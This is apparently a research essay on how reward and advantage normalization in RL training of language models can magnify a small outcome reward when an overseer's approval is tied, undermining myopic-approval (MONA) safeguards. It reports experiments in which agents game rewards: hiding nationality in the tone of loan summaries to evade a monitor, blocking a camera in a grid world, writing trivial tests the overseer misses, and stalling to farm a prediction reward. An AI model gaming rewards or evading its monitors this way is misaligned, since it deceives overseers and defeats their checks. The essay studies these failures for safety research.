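Dividing all advantages by the same number keeps the relative weight of approval and outcome the same on every prompt. In the test-writing example, the overseer marks trivial tests down by 0.4 on some problems and can't recognize them on others, where the outcome reward gives them an extra 0.05. If the batch contains equal numbers of both kinds of problem, its spread is 0.143. The advantage gaps are then 2.80 against trivial tests and 0.35 in their favour, which keeps the eight-to-one ratio the designer intended. With group normalization, the same rewards produced gaps of 1.99 against trivial tests and 2.31 in their favour.

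The weight *w* fails to limit the outcome's influence only when approval barely varies across most of the batch. There is then little approval signal to outweigh the outcome, so the outcome drives a full-size update. In the worked example, normalization makes the outcome's advantages 46 times larger, and they grow by the same factor relative to any loss term outside the advantage, such as a bonus for varied behaviour. Zheng and colleagues put their penalty for drifting from the original model inside the reward, so the division rescales it together with the outcome, and the penalty's variation adds to the divisor.

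The table below shows how late in training this happens when approval is yes-or-no. In this example, the critic knows the approval rate and the 25% success rate, but it can't tell which steps the overseer will reject. Approval and outcome are independent, and *w* is 0.05. The last column gives the corresponding figure for group normalization, the fraction of groups of eight in which approval is tied and outcomes differ.

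| Approval rate | Outcome share in the batch | Effective weight, batch normalization | Groups decided by outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.10 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.17 | 39% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 0.49 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 32% | 1.31 | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.31 | 90% |

At an approval rate of 99%, a rejected step in a failed episode still gets an advantage of −9.8 under batch normalization, while an approved step in a successful episode gets +0.47.

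PPO's clipping can compress that difference. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, the sign of the advantage determines whether the clip applies above or below the step's old probability. The size of the advantage doesn't change the limit. If several passes over the batch push both samples to their limits, their probabilities will have changed by similar percentages even though their advantages differ twenty-fold.

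### Return scaling

Return scaling divides by the variation of returns, and these returns still include the approval that the critic later subtracts. Schaul and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward leaves the variance of the rewards unchanged but can greatly change the scale of the returns. A return then depends on how many steps remain, so steady approval can keep the divisor large, but only if returns cover several steps.

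A common method, which Zheng and colleagues describe, divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards. VecNormalize, in the software library Stable-Baselines3, uses a method of this kind. As an example, suppose that episodes last ten steps, approval is 1 at every step, the success rate is 25% and *w* = 0.05. With a discount of 0.99 and a fresh start for each episode, the rolling sum rises from 1 at the first step to 9.6 at the tenth, even though approval is constant. The sum's standard deviation is 2.7, so the division reduces the outcome's contribution from 0.05 to 0.018.

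MONA's short horizon removes this protection. If the trainer treats each step as its own episode, or sets the discount to zero, the sum is just a single reward of 1.00 or 1.05. Its spread is 0.0217, and the division enlarges the outcome 46-fold. It enlarges approval by the same factor, but the critic learns to predict that part. (Code that also caps scaled rewards at 10 would have the opposite effect here. It would cut 46.2 and 48.5 to the same value and erase the outcome.)

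The speed of this change depends on how the code averages. Suppose approval has a spread of 0.4 in the first half of training and none in the second, with the same mean throughout. An average over the whole run still gives a divisor of 0.28 at the end, so the effective weight is 0.18. With a moving average that no longer reflects the first half, the effective weight is the full 2.31.

PopArt, introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016), uses a moving average to track the mean μ and spread σ of the critic's targets, and trains the critic on targets rescaled by them. Each time μ and σ change, it adjusts the critic's last layer so that the predictions in original units stay the same. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to policy updates. The policy's advantage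 becomes the return minus the prediction, divided by σ, so the effective weight is *w*/σ.

In the ten-step example without discounting, the returns run from about 10 at the first step to 1 at the last, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Constant approval would therefore keep σ large if the code used every return separately. But Hessel and colleagues average the targets within each rollout, which is 100 interactions in their experiments, before they update μ and σ. If each rollout were exactly one ten-step episode, its average would always be 5.5 plus the outcome term, so constant approval would not affect σ, which would be 0.0217. If episodes differ in length, or a rollout covers only part of one, approval contributes to σ again.

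Hessel and colleagues set a lower limit of 0.0001 for σ, which is far too small to prevent the enlargement. Their statistics move by 0.03% per rollout and so mostly reflect the last few thousand rollouts. After a long period of flat approval, the first rejected step would have an advantage of about −46. PopArt is known to have trouble with sudden changes in scale. In the Atari game Asterix, where the score resets to zero after a million points, Schaul and colleagues saw PopArt's scale jump and the agent's performance collapse repeatedly. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) suggests that updates made before the statistics have adapted may explain PopArt's poor results with its own Atari agent.

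Hessel and colleagues also keep a separate μ and σ for every task, so that all tasks have a similar impact on training. In approval-plus-outcome training, this would bring back the distortion between groups, but between tasks instead, because a task on which the overseer approves of everything would get its own small divisor.

According to Adkins and colleagues, DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) divides advantages by the difference between moving averages of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, or by a threshold if the difference is smaller. With one-step returns of 1.00 and 1.05, the difference is 0.05, which equals *w*. Without the threshold, the effective weight would therefore be 1 for any *w*, and the code would divide by zero if fewer than 5% of steps came from successful episodes, because both percentiles would be 1.00. With a threshold of 1, the effective weight can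 never exceed *w*.

The next table gives the effective weight for each divisor in the ten-step example, once the statistics have adapted to flat approval:

| Divisor | Returns over ten steps | One-step returns |
|---|---|---|
| Batch spread of advantages | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Spread of a rolling discounted sum | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| PopArt, every return counted separately | 0.017 | 2.31 |
| PopArt, returns averaged over each episode | 2.31 | 2.31 |
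| Percentile range | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| Percentile range, threshold of 1 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

Values below 0.05 mean that the division shrinks the whole advantage, approval included, so the exchange rate stays the same.

Dividing by the spread of the rewards rather than the returns gives no protection at any horizon, because adding a constant to the rewards does not change their spread. Zheng and colleagues describe a version that also subtracts the mean and then clips the result. With a clipping limit of 0.3, one of their settings, every success in a flat-approval batch would get a reward of +0.3 and every failure −0.3, again whatever the value of *w*.

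Even the favourable entries in the table hold only if the code does not normalize the advantages afterwards. Once the critic has adapted, scaling all rewards by a common factor scales all advantages by the same factor, and normalizing the advantages across the batch cancels it.

### Adam can enlarge the signal again

Switching off advantage normalization still leaves a division in the optimizer. Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2014 and which Adkins and colleagues use for both the policy and the critic, computes the step for each parameter as

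$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon'}$$

Here *m* is a moving average of the parameter's recent gradients, *v* is a moving average of their squares, η is the learning rate, and ε′ is a small constant. If all gradients become 46 times smaller, *m* and √*v* both shrink by that factor and the step hardly changes. If approval stays flat for a long stretch of training, Adam can therefore restore the outcome signal to nearly full size, even when advantages are only mean-centered.

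Adam takes some time to do this because *v* still reflects earlier gradients. With a typical decay rate of 0.999, √*v* takes about 7,700 updates to fall 46-fold. The batch settings of Hsu and colleagues give about 310 updates per batch, so the fall would take about 25 batches in a run of 500. A decay rate of 0.95 would shorten it to about 150 updates.

The constant ε′ limits this effect. Schaul and colleagues plotted update sizes for 12 Atari games with ε′ = 0.001. Large losses led to updates of about the same size, while losses below roughly 1 led to smaller ones. The limit can matter for a language model because each parameter's gradient is tiny. If a total gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 7 billion parameters, each one has a gradient of about 0.000012. Dividing that by 46 leaves the step almost unchanged when ε′ is 10<sup>−8</sup>, but reduces it to about a fifth when ε′ is 10<sup>−6</sup>.

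Adam does not enlarge updates from the outcome reward if other gradients keep *v* high. Within a single update, Adam rescales the combined gradient of all samples, so a success still counts as much as 0.05 units of approval. The same is approximately true across updates within Adam's memory. Suppose that one update in ten comes from strong approval differences, with gradients 46 times as large as those from the outcome. These keep √*v* at about a third of the size of the large gradients, so the outcome-only updates remain small. A penalty for drifting from a reference model can also keep *v* high, as can the critic's loss if the critic and the policy share a network.

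The Atari experiments of Schaul and colleagues fit this distinction, although they used a value-based agent, not PPO, and mostly one run per game. When the network learned a single prediction, rescaling its errors made no meaningful difference to performance, a result they attribute mainly to Adam. When ten predictions with errors of very different sizes shared a network, rescaling each one separately helped a great deal, because Adam had compensated for the overall scale of the errors but not for their relative sizes.

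However, Adam keeps a separate *v* for each parameter. If some parameters affect only situations in which the overseer approves of everything, large gradients elsewhere in the network do not shrink their steps. The outcome reward can then update those parameters with nearly full-sized steps, while approval still dominates the updates to the rest.

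## Theory: what a small weight controls when approval is tied

There is a good argument that a small weight gives no protection when approval is tied, in which case the rescaling matters little. Suppose two steps have the same approval, but one leads to success more often. That step has the higher mixed reward whether *w* is 0.5, 0.05 or 0.000001, so an agent that maximizes its reward will always choose it. Dividing by the spread multiplies both rewards by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. On this view, normalization only makes the agent arrive at the same behaviour sooner, and a designer who relied on a small *w* in tied situations was relying on slow training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) similarly treats the division as an adaptive step size.

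### Any nonzero weight restores the incentive

MONA's central theorem supports this argument. Farquhar and colleagues represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. Some nodes stand for the agent's decision and others for its utility, the quantities that training maximizes. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get more utility by controlling that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows that a graph allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

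In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node for the current step. The current action affects each later state in turn, and each state affects its own reward, so the agent has a control incentive over everything up to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the only utility nodes are the current step's immediate reward and its approval. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to a utility node, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current step.

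Farquhar and colleagues did not apply the theorem to a mixed reward, but extending it takes only a short inference. Adding *w·o* to the reward of a step makes the final outcome part of that step's utility. A path then runs from the action through the later states to the outcome, which restores the incentive to control those states. The graph does not include the size of *w*, so the path remains unless *w* = 0. The approval of later steps stays outside the utility, so the agent still has no incentive to control that approval.

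*Agent Incentives* proves that a path produces an incentive in at least one model that fits the graph, but the theorem does not measure how strong that incentive is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains control incentives by asking whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling the variable. Neither result shows how far training moves a real policy. The absence of an incentive also does not guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a MONA agent could still find a multi-step hack by accident if the first step earns high approval for other reasons.

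Even for an optimal agent, *w* limits how much approval the outcome can outweigh. Farquhar and colleagues expect that opaque strategies will usually have extra disadvantages, and a bonus of at most 0.05 cannot outweigh a disadvantage of 0.06. Group normalization preserves this limit only when the disadvantage is counted in the reward, not outside it.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

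The most common cost outside the reward is the KL penalty. Many trainers compare the policy with a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and optimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the weight of the penalty on it. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), trainers use the penalty to guard against degraded language, over-optimization of the reward and the loss of earlier skills.

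With this penalty, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the best step. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note, the optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When the overseer approves of all steps equally, approval multiplies every step's probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. If the choice of step determines whether the episode succeeds, the odds of success become the reference odds times *e*<sup>*w*/β</sup>. With mean-centering only, *w* = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that factor is *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65. A policy that started at 25% success would end at about 35%, however long training continued. If the overseer preferred one step by 0.4, that would change the odds by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55.

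So the small weight does protect something, but only in combination with β:

| β | Change in the odds of success at *w* = 0.05 | Success rate, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.65 | 35% |
| 0.04 | × 3.5 | 54% |
| 0.01 | × 148 | 98% |
| 0 | no limit | 100% |

Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default at the time in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The last row has no penalty, and the original argument is correct for an agent that trains to the optimum.

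Group normalization removes *w* from the exponent. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimum for a binary reward that GRPO has divided by the group's spread. If *p* is the success rate of the policy that produced the samples and ε is negligible, the reference odds of success are multiplied by

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

A mixed reward with flat approval is a binary reward times *w* plus a constant, so the same formula applies for any *w*. The square root is never more than one half. At β = 0.1 the factor is therefore at least *e*<sup>20</sup>, about 485 million. Suppose that success requires a trick that the reference policy would use once in a million attempts. With mean-centering only, the optimal policy would use it 1.65 times in a million. With group normalization, it would use the trick at least 99.8% of the time.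 (Training would first have to stumble on it, which at that rate takes about 125,000 groups of eight.)

Vojnovic and Yun describe the division as changing the penalty from β to β times the spread. For the flat group of eight, this lowers the penalty from 0.1 to 0.0022. For the group with an approval spread of 0.2, the penalty is 0.020, so the penalty on drift is about nine times weaker where the overseer has no preference. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) expresses a similar contrast as the KL distance between the initial policy and the optimal one. When β is large, this distance is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/2β² for a raw binary reward and 1/2β² for a standardized one. Weighting the outcome by *w* multiplies the first distance by *w*² and leaves the second unchanged.

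These formulas idealize GRPO in two ways. First, they use a different penalty from GRPO's, which Vojnovic and Yun show has the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π). This difference barely changes the example. Under their condition for large groups, a policy that starts at 25% ends at 36.6% with mean-centering only and at 99.4% with group normalization. Other implementations of the penalty can have a larger effect. Shah and colleagues examined one that puts the penalty in the loss but has an average gradient of zero, so it does not pull the policy toward the reference at all.

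The second idealization is that training reaches the optimum. Mroueh trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO and β = 0.1. The reward had no approval term, so the experiment corresponds to a run in which approval is always tied. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass over the data. This is far smaller than a 485-million-fold change in the odds, but it is more than mean-centering with *w* = 0.05 could produce, because multiplying every question's odds by 1.65 would raise an average of 21% to at most 30.5%.

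This analysis assumes that the penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO. PPO-style training from human feedback usually subtracts it from the reward instead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that group normalization then rescales the penalty as well. In a group with tied approval, dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the outcome and the penalty by the same factor, so the policy would still settle at 1.65 times the reference odds.

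Even with the division switched off, a small *w* can still have a large effect if the trainer lowers β to compensate. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning routes for vehicles, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, so group normalization at least doubles the advantages. Trainers tuned β for these larger advantages, and without normalization the same penalty can stop the policy from improving. If a trainer cuts β from 0.1 to 0.02 to restore progress, the outcome's factor when approval is tied rises from 1.65 to 12.

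The KL penalty also limits how often behaviour changes, regardless of how harmful the change is. Farquhar and colleagues object that KL distance is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Choosing the right β is also hard when the overseer cannot detect the hack that the penalty is meant to prevent.

### Shared parameters can reverse the direction

If the agent learns each situation separately, as Mroueh's analysis assumes, normalization changes only the speed of learning. With shared parameters, habits carry over from one situation to another, and the extra weight that group normalization gives to situations where approval is tied can change which habit the agent learns.

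In the earlier test-writing example, trivial tests lose 0.4 in approval on problems where the overseer recognizes them and gain 0.05 from the outcome on problems where approval is tied. Suppose the model cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart, so it has one general tendency to write trivial tests or good ones. With mean-centering alone, training reinforces trivial tests only if problems with tied approval are more than eight times as common as the others.

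After group normalization, trivial tests become more frequent if they earn the higher reward on a majority of problems. Each group contains just two reward values, and dividing by the spread puts them equally far apart whether the original gap was 0.4 or 0.05. The result therefore doesn't depend on *w* or on how strongly the overseer disapproves. If the overseer recognizes trivial tests on a third of the problems, mean-centering alone makes them rarer, while group normalization makes them more frequent.

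With enough training, a capable model might learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart and write trivial tests only where they go unnoticed. The original argument would then apply again to the tied problems, subject to any limit the KL penalty imposes. How soon this happens depends on the size of the updates, so a training run may end before it does.

### Why approval is flat

Whether the extra influence of the outcome is harmful depends on why the overseer gave equal scores.

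Sometimes every sample gets the maximum score. In the test-writing task, part of the reward depended on writing the requested number of tests. The model met this requirement almost immediately, and after that, this part of the reward had little effect on training.

A coarse scale can also hide real differences. In the loan task, a monitor rated each summary for references to nationality with a whole number from 0 to 10, which Farquhar and colleagues converted into a penalty between 0 and 1. One point on the scale was therefore worth 0.1, twice the outcome weight in the examples here. Any difference too small to change the rating had no effect on the reward.

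In other cases the steps are equivalent, such as two ways of opening the same file. Differences in outcome then come from luck or later steps, and enlarging them mostly adds noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of GRPO's normalized update. All else equal, this bound rises as a prompt's reward variance falls.

The most serious case is an overseer who cannot see a difference that matters. In the loan task, the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both the MONA agent and the ordinary agent, even though the ordinary agent was hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training, which would mean the monitor had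 almost nothing to distinguish from the start.

We can use these numbers to estimate how a mixed reward would behave there. The smallest nonzero penalty was 0.1, so an average below 0.002 means the monitor penalized fewer than 2% of the summaries. At least 85% of groups of eight would then be exact ties. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an honest summary has an expected outcome of 0.4 and a summary that perfectly conveys nationality has an outcome of 1. With *w* = 0.05, β = 0.1 and mean-centering only, the outcome term would raise the odds of the dishonest summary by a factor of 1.35. With group normalization and large groups, the factor would be at least 700 in the tied groups.

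The dishonest summary would also work with little coordination with the later decision step. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of the original model, they found that the early hack needed little such coordination. A version that depended on the agent's own decisions emerged later in training.

The approval scores are equal in all these cases, so the training algorithm cannot use them to distinguish a trick the overseer missed from a brilliant move the overseer failed to appreciate. Designers add the outcome reward partly to encourage such brilliant moves, but group normalization strengthens the reinforcement of both.

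### Shortening the horizon or leaving the outcome out

Farquhar and colleagues offer a different compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, which they call M-step myopia. Training credits each step with the immediate rewards of the next few steps and then with the overseer's approval of what follows:

$$C_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r^I_i + \gamma\, r^I_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^M r^I_{i+M}\right] + r^A_{i+M+1}$$

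Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the credit for step *i*, *M* sets the horizon, and γ is the discount, which reduces the value of later rewards. The sum excludes rewards beyond the horizon, so no later division can enlarge them. With a discount alone, distant rewards stay in the sum. At γ = 0.74, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.05, and normalization can cancel that weight just as it cancels *w*.

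A short horizon helps only against hacks that take longer than the horizon. In the camera grid world, the hack became more common as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon. When they changed the environment so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, longer horizons became safe. But a designer who doesn't know what the hack looks like won't know how many steps it takes. In the test-writing and loan tasks, each episode has only two steps, so no horizon lies between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

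With a longer horizon, rewards beyond it can still shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards within it. Farquhar and colleagues find this interaction hard to predict, though they expect it to be less harmful than optimizing for the distant rewards directly. A longer horizon can also reduce performance. In one small example of theirs, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

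Only leaving the outcome out (*w* = 0) completely removes the incentive in the theorem. In the grid-world data that Farquhar and colleagues released and Heath re-examined, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. These two extremes do not show what a small outcome weight would do. The test-writing experiment does not show this either, because the ordinary agent's score for the tests had only a tenth of the weight of its score for the code, which is an outcome weight of 10 relative to approval.

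Without an outcome term, an exact tie in approval gives every sample an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from that group and keeps any hack it already knows. Farquhar and colleagues showed that MONA can remove an existing hack. They started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as an untrained policy did. But in that experiment, approval came from a policy that solves the task as intended, so it differed between the two behaviours.

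## Controlled experiments in which a small reward term took over the update

Dividing by a group's spread can ruin a training run even when the term it enlarges is worth only a hundredth of the main reward. The clearest evidence comes from Wang, who supported the proof of the cancellation with a large set of training runs. Task success is the large term in these runs, as it is in the proof, whereas in approval-plus-outcome training the outcome reward is the small term.

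### A prediction reward worth 1% of success

Wang trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent has up to 50 steps and gets a reward of 10 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicts a few features of its next observation, such as its location and the state of the containers. A program scores the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent gets an added reward of 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. These changes add up to at most 1 over an episode, so the total prediction reward is at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

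Each update used groups of four attempts at the same task. The code pooled all the steps in a group, up to 200, and divided by their common spread. Each run lasted 150 updates and used about a quarter of the usual training for ALFWorld.

The study lists 74 training runs, three of which were unfinished at publication. Wang preregistered predictions for them by publishing a cryptographic hash of each prediction before the run ended. Some predictions were wrong. For example, Wang expected the 8B model to collapse last, but it collapsed before the 4B model.

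All eleven runs that kept this reward in place under unmodified group division collapsed. Wang excludes from this count the runs in a synthetic environment where the agent almost never succeeded to begin with. The 4B model's success rate rose to 34.4% by update 25, then fell, and was zero from update 85. The 8B model's success rate reached zero at update 65 and the 1.7B model's at update 30. By the end, all three models predicted perfectly but used all 50 steps without finishing a task.

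In a replay, the collapsed 1.7B model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy model, and visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. It predicted so well because it rarely moved, which made its next observation easy to predict. It also made fewer invalid actions than the healthy model (0.5% against 17.3%), even though it solved no tasks.

The collapse is a feedback loop. In a group where every attempt fails, only the small terms differ, so training reinforces predictable behaviour. The agent then explores less and succeeds less often, which produces more all-fail groups. In a run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from a little over half to 100%, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse. The success rate reached zero at update 85 with groups of four, at update 135 with groups of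 eight and at update 80 with groups of sixteen.

### Changing the coefficient, then the normalizer

The theory predicts that a smaller coefficient will not help, and Wang varied it tenfold on the 4B model to check:

| Coefficient | Scale of the enlarged advantages | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the prediction reward for a whole episode was at most a thousandth of the reward for success, and the agent still collapsed. With mean-centering only, a coefficient of 0.1 gave advantages of about ±0.1.

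Each invalid action also incurred a penalty of 0.1, which varies within all-fail groups too. With a coefficient of 0.01, the prediction rewards have a spread of at most 0.01, and penalties on just 1% of the steps would have about the same spread. The penalty may therefore have supplied much of the variation at the low end of the sweep. Wang did not log the two contributions separately, and advantages dominated by the penalty would not depend on the coefficient either. But the baseline runs had the same penalty and the same division and never collapsed, so the collapse still depended on the prediction reward.

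The next table compares 4B runs that differ in their reward or normalization. The middle column averages the last six validation rounds, each with 32 games. The last column comes from a later test of the final model on 140 games. The 95% intervals around mid-range scores in that test are about ±8 points.

| Run | Success in training | Success on 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward, group division | 49.5% | 42.9% |
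| Prediction reward, group division | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, mean-centering only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, mean-centering only | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Random reward of equal variance, group division | 23.4% | not tested |
| Prediction reward normalized separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |

The second and third runs differ only in the division by the spread. Switching it off raised final success from 1.0% to 51.6%, slightly above the baseline. With mean-centering alone, the prediction reward neither helped nor clearly hurt, as expected of a term 1% the size of the main reward.

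Dropping the all-fail groups while keeping the division also prevented the collapse, which supports the explanation that these groups cause it. This method discards between 23% and 77% of the samples in each update. During training it appeared to score about ten points below the baseline, but on 140 games the gap was two points.

### Noise and separate normalization

The agent can raise its prediction reward through its actions. To test whether this control matters, Wang replaced the reward with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, 26 points below the baseline, but never became stuck at zero. Enlarged noise can therefore greatly reduce success by itself, but a complete takeover seems to require a signal the agent can control.

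A reward that stops varying should have much less effect. In another run, the agent earned the small reward for stating confidence, and it soon stated full confidence every time. It finished training at 49.5%, the same as the baseline, although it scored 38.6% in the 140-game test. A reward for improvements in prediction accuracy kept varying, and two runs that used it ended at 28.1% and 34.4%.

Wang also normalized the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution to the advantage at the coefficient. This prevented the collapse, but the first run scored 27.9% on the 140-game test against 42.9% for its baseline, and a second run with a different random seed scored 32.1% against 40.7%. Both runs fell short even though the contribution was about 0.07, less than the 0.098 that did no harm under mean-centering. Wang's explanation is that separate normalization keeps the pressure from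 this reward the same size even when the real differences are close to zero, whereas under mean-centering the pressure shrinks with them. The evidence for the shortfall is moderate, since the second run finished training slightly above its baseline.

### Collapsed agents did not recover

None of Wang's attempts to rescue a collapsed agent worked. The 1.7B model's success rate stayed at zero for another 120 updates with the coefficient unchanged. In a 4B run, Wang gradually lowered the coefficient to zero, but the success rate began its final decline while the coefficient was still about 0.068. It did not recover during the last 30 or so updates, when the coefficient was below 0.01. A run with a faster schedule, which removed the reward before the decline began, ended at 40.1% success.

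Wang also switched off the division in advantage normalization for 50 updates on a collapsed 4B agent. The advantages shrank from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, as intended, but the agent had zero success in all 11 evaluations. By then every attempt failed and nearly every prediction was correct, so rewards hardly differed between samples, and fixing the normalization did not give the agent any successes to learn from.

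Wang's rule for warning of a collapse requires three signs: the policy's randomness has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes have reached 95% of the maximum length. The rule flagged three collapses that had not been used to set its thresholds, 73, 53 and 13 updates before they happened, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Falling randomness alone was a poor sign because it also occurred in agents that were getting better at the task.

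### Other algorithms and a second environment

Wang tried the same prediction reward with other ways of computing advantages. GiGPO, which keeps the group divisor, also collapsed to zero. Three methods without a group divisor did not collapse. PPO with a critic ended at 37.5%, though it had no baseline run. RLOO, which compares each sample with the average of the others, reached 40.6%, against a baseline of 44.8%. REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the whole batch, reached 48.4%, against a baseline of 55.2%.

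The last result fits the earlier analysis of batch normalization, because successful attempts anywhere in the batch keep the divisor large, even for groups in which every attempt failed.

WebShop, a simulated online shop, tests whether the collapse requires groups in which every attempt fails. The agent earns a continuous score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches a request, so all-fail groups in the strict sense do not form, although a group can still tie at a perfect score. In a version with 1,000 products, success with the prediction reward still stayed near zero from the start and ended at 1.0%, against 60.4% for the baseline. With mean-centering only, it ended at 59.4%. In the full shop, with 1.18 million products, the agent kept pace with its baseline for about 60 updates and then collapsed, ending at 0.5% against 29.2%.

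Some collapses in the study did not involve normalization, so a drop to zero success does not by itself prove that normalization was responsible. Wang also taught the models to predict through a separate supervised loss, which bypasses the advantage. This did no harm at 4B, where training on shuffled or meaningless targets helped at least as much as training on correct ones. At 8B, two of three runs with correct targets fell to zero success. Halving the loss's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.05 on one of those seeds gave 65.1% success.

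Most of the study's runs that isolate the mechanism used a single random seed, and all the comparisons used one model family, one training framework and a reduced budget. Healthy 4B runs that differed only in their seed ended between 4 and 17 points apart, so differences of ten points are hard to interpret. The contrast between 1% and 50% still holds, especially as the collapse recurred with a second seed.

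### Penalties for long answers

Length penalties are closer to approval that has saturated at its maximum. Once all the answers in a group are correct, the main reward is tied at the top, and only the penalty distinguishes them. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested a penalty that applies only to correct answers and grows with their length relative to the group. It can never exceed its coefficient. They trained with GRPO and compared two coefficients after 800 updates, on the MATH500 benchmark and on harder competition problems from AIME 2024:

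| Coefficient | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2 | 5,788 | 41.0 | 12,885 |
| 0.01 | 76.0 | 1,349 | 41.4 | 9,544 |
| 0.2 | 60.5 | 1,265 | 41.3 | 10,412 |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, every correct answer still earned at least 0.99, but answers on MATH500 became 77% shorter and the score fell by 11 points. With a coefficient of 0.2, answers became 78% shorter and the score fell by a further 15.5 points, so the size of the coefficient still affected the score. On AIME, where correct answers are less common, neither coefficient lowered the score. Group normalization would produce this difference between the benchmarks if the penalty dominated the update mainly on easy problems.

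Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the effect to a different division. Their penalty divides length by the group's spread of lengths, which becomes tiny when the model answers an easy problem in much the same way every time. A few extra tokens can then trigger most of the penalty. This explains why the penalty reacts to such small differences, but the penalty is still capped at 0.01. GRPO's own division turns a reward gap of 0.01 into a full-size advantage, so both divisions probably contributed, though no run separates their effects.

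Their own method multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length. In an all-correct group, longer-than-average answers still tend to get negative advantages, however weak the factor is. Subtracting the group mean would produce the same signs on its own, but dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the advantages large. They therefore drop groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward. *APR* (2026) penalizes redundant reasoning and drops all-correct groups for the same reason, noting that tuning the penalty's coefficient may have little effect in those groups.

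Kassenaar and colleagues trained without the division. Their model chooses how long to reason, and over three seeds its answers on MATH500 were on average 41% shorter than the original model's, with accuracy of 78.2% compared with the original's 79.6%. This shows that a length incentive can work with mean-centering alone, but they report no matching run with the division, so its effect in this setup is unknown.

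### Penalties for using a tool

Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, trained a 4B model to answer questions in 22 languages, with a translation tool it could call at most twice per answer. Without a penalty for using the tool, the model called it almost everywhere. With penalty strengths between 0.05 and 0.3, tool use settled at the same low level each time.

The penalty suppressed tool use even where the tool raised the score by more than the penalty. On multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages, the model scored 76.0% when it could use the tool without penalty. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per call, it scored 48.7%, about where it had started, and almost never used the tool. The penalty for two calls was at most 0.2, while the tool raised the score by about 0.27. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives that,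 if a wrong answer scores zero, tool use lowers the average reward only when the gain in accuracy is smaller than the penalty. In these languages the gain was larger, so a policy that maximized average reward there would have kept using the tool.

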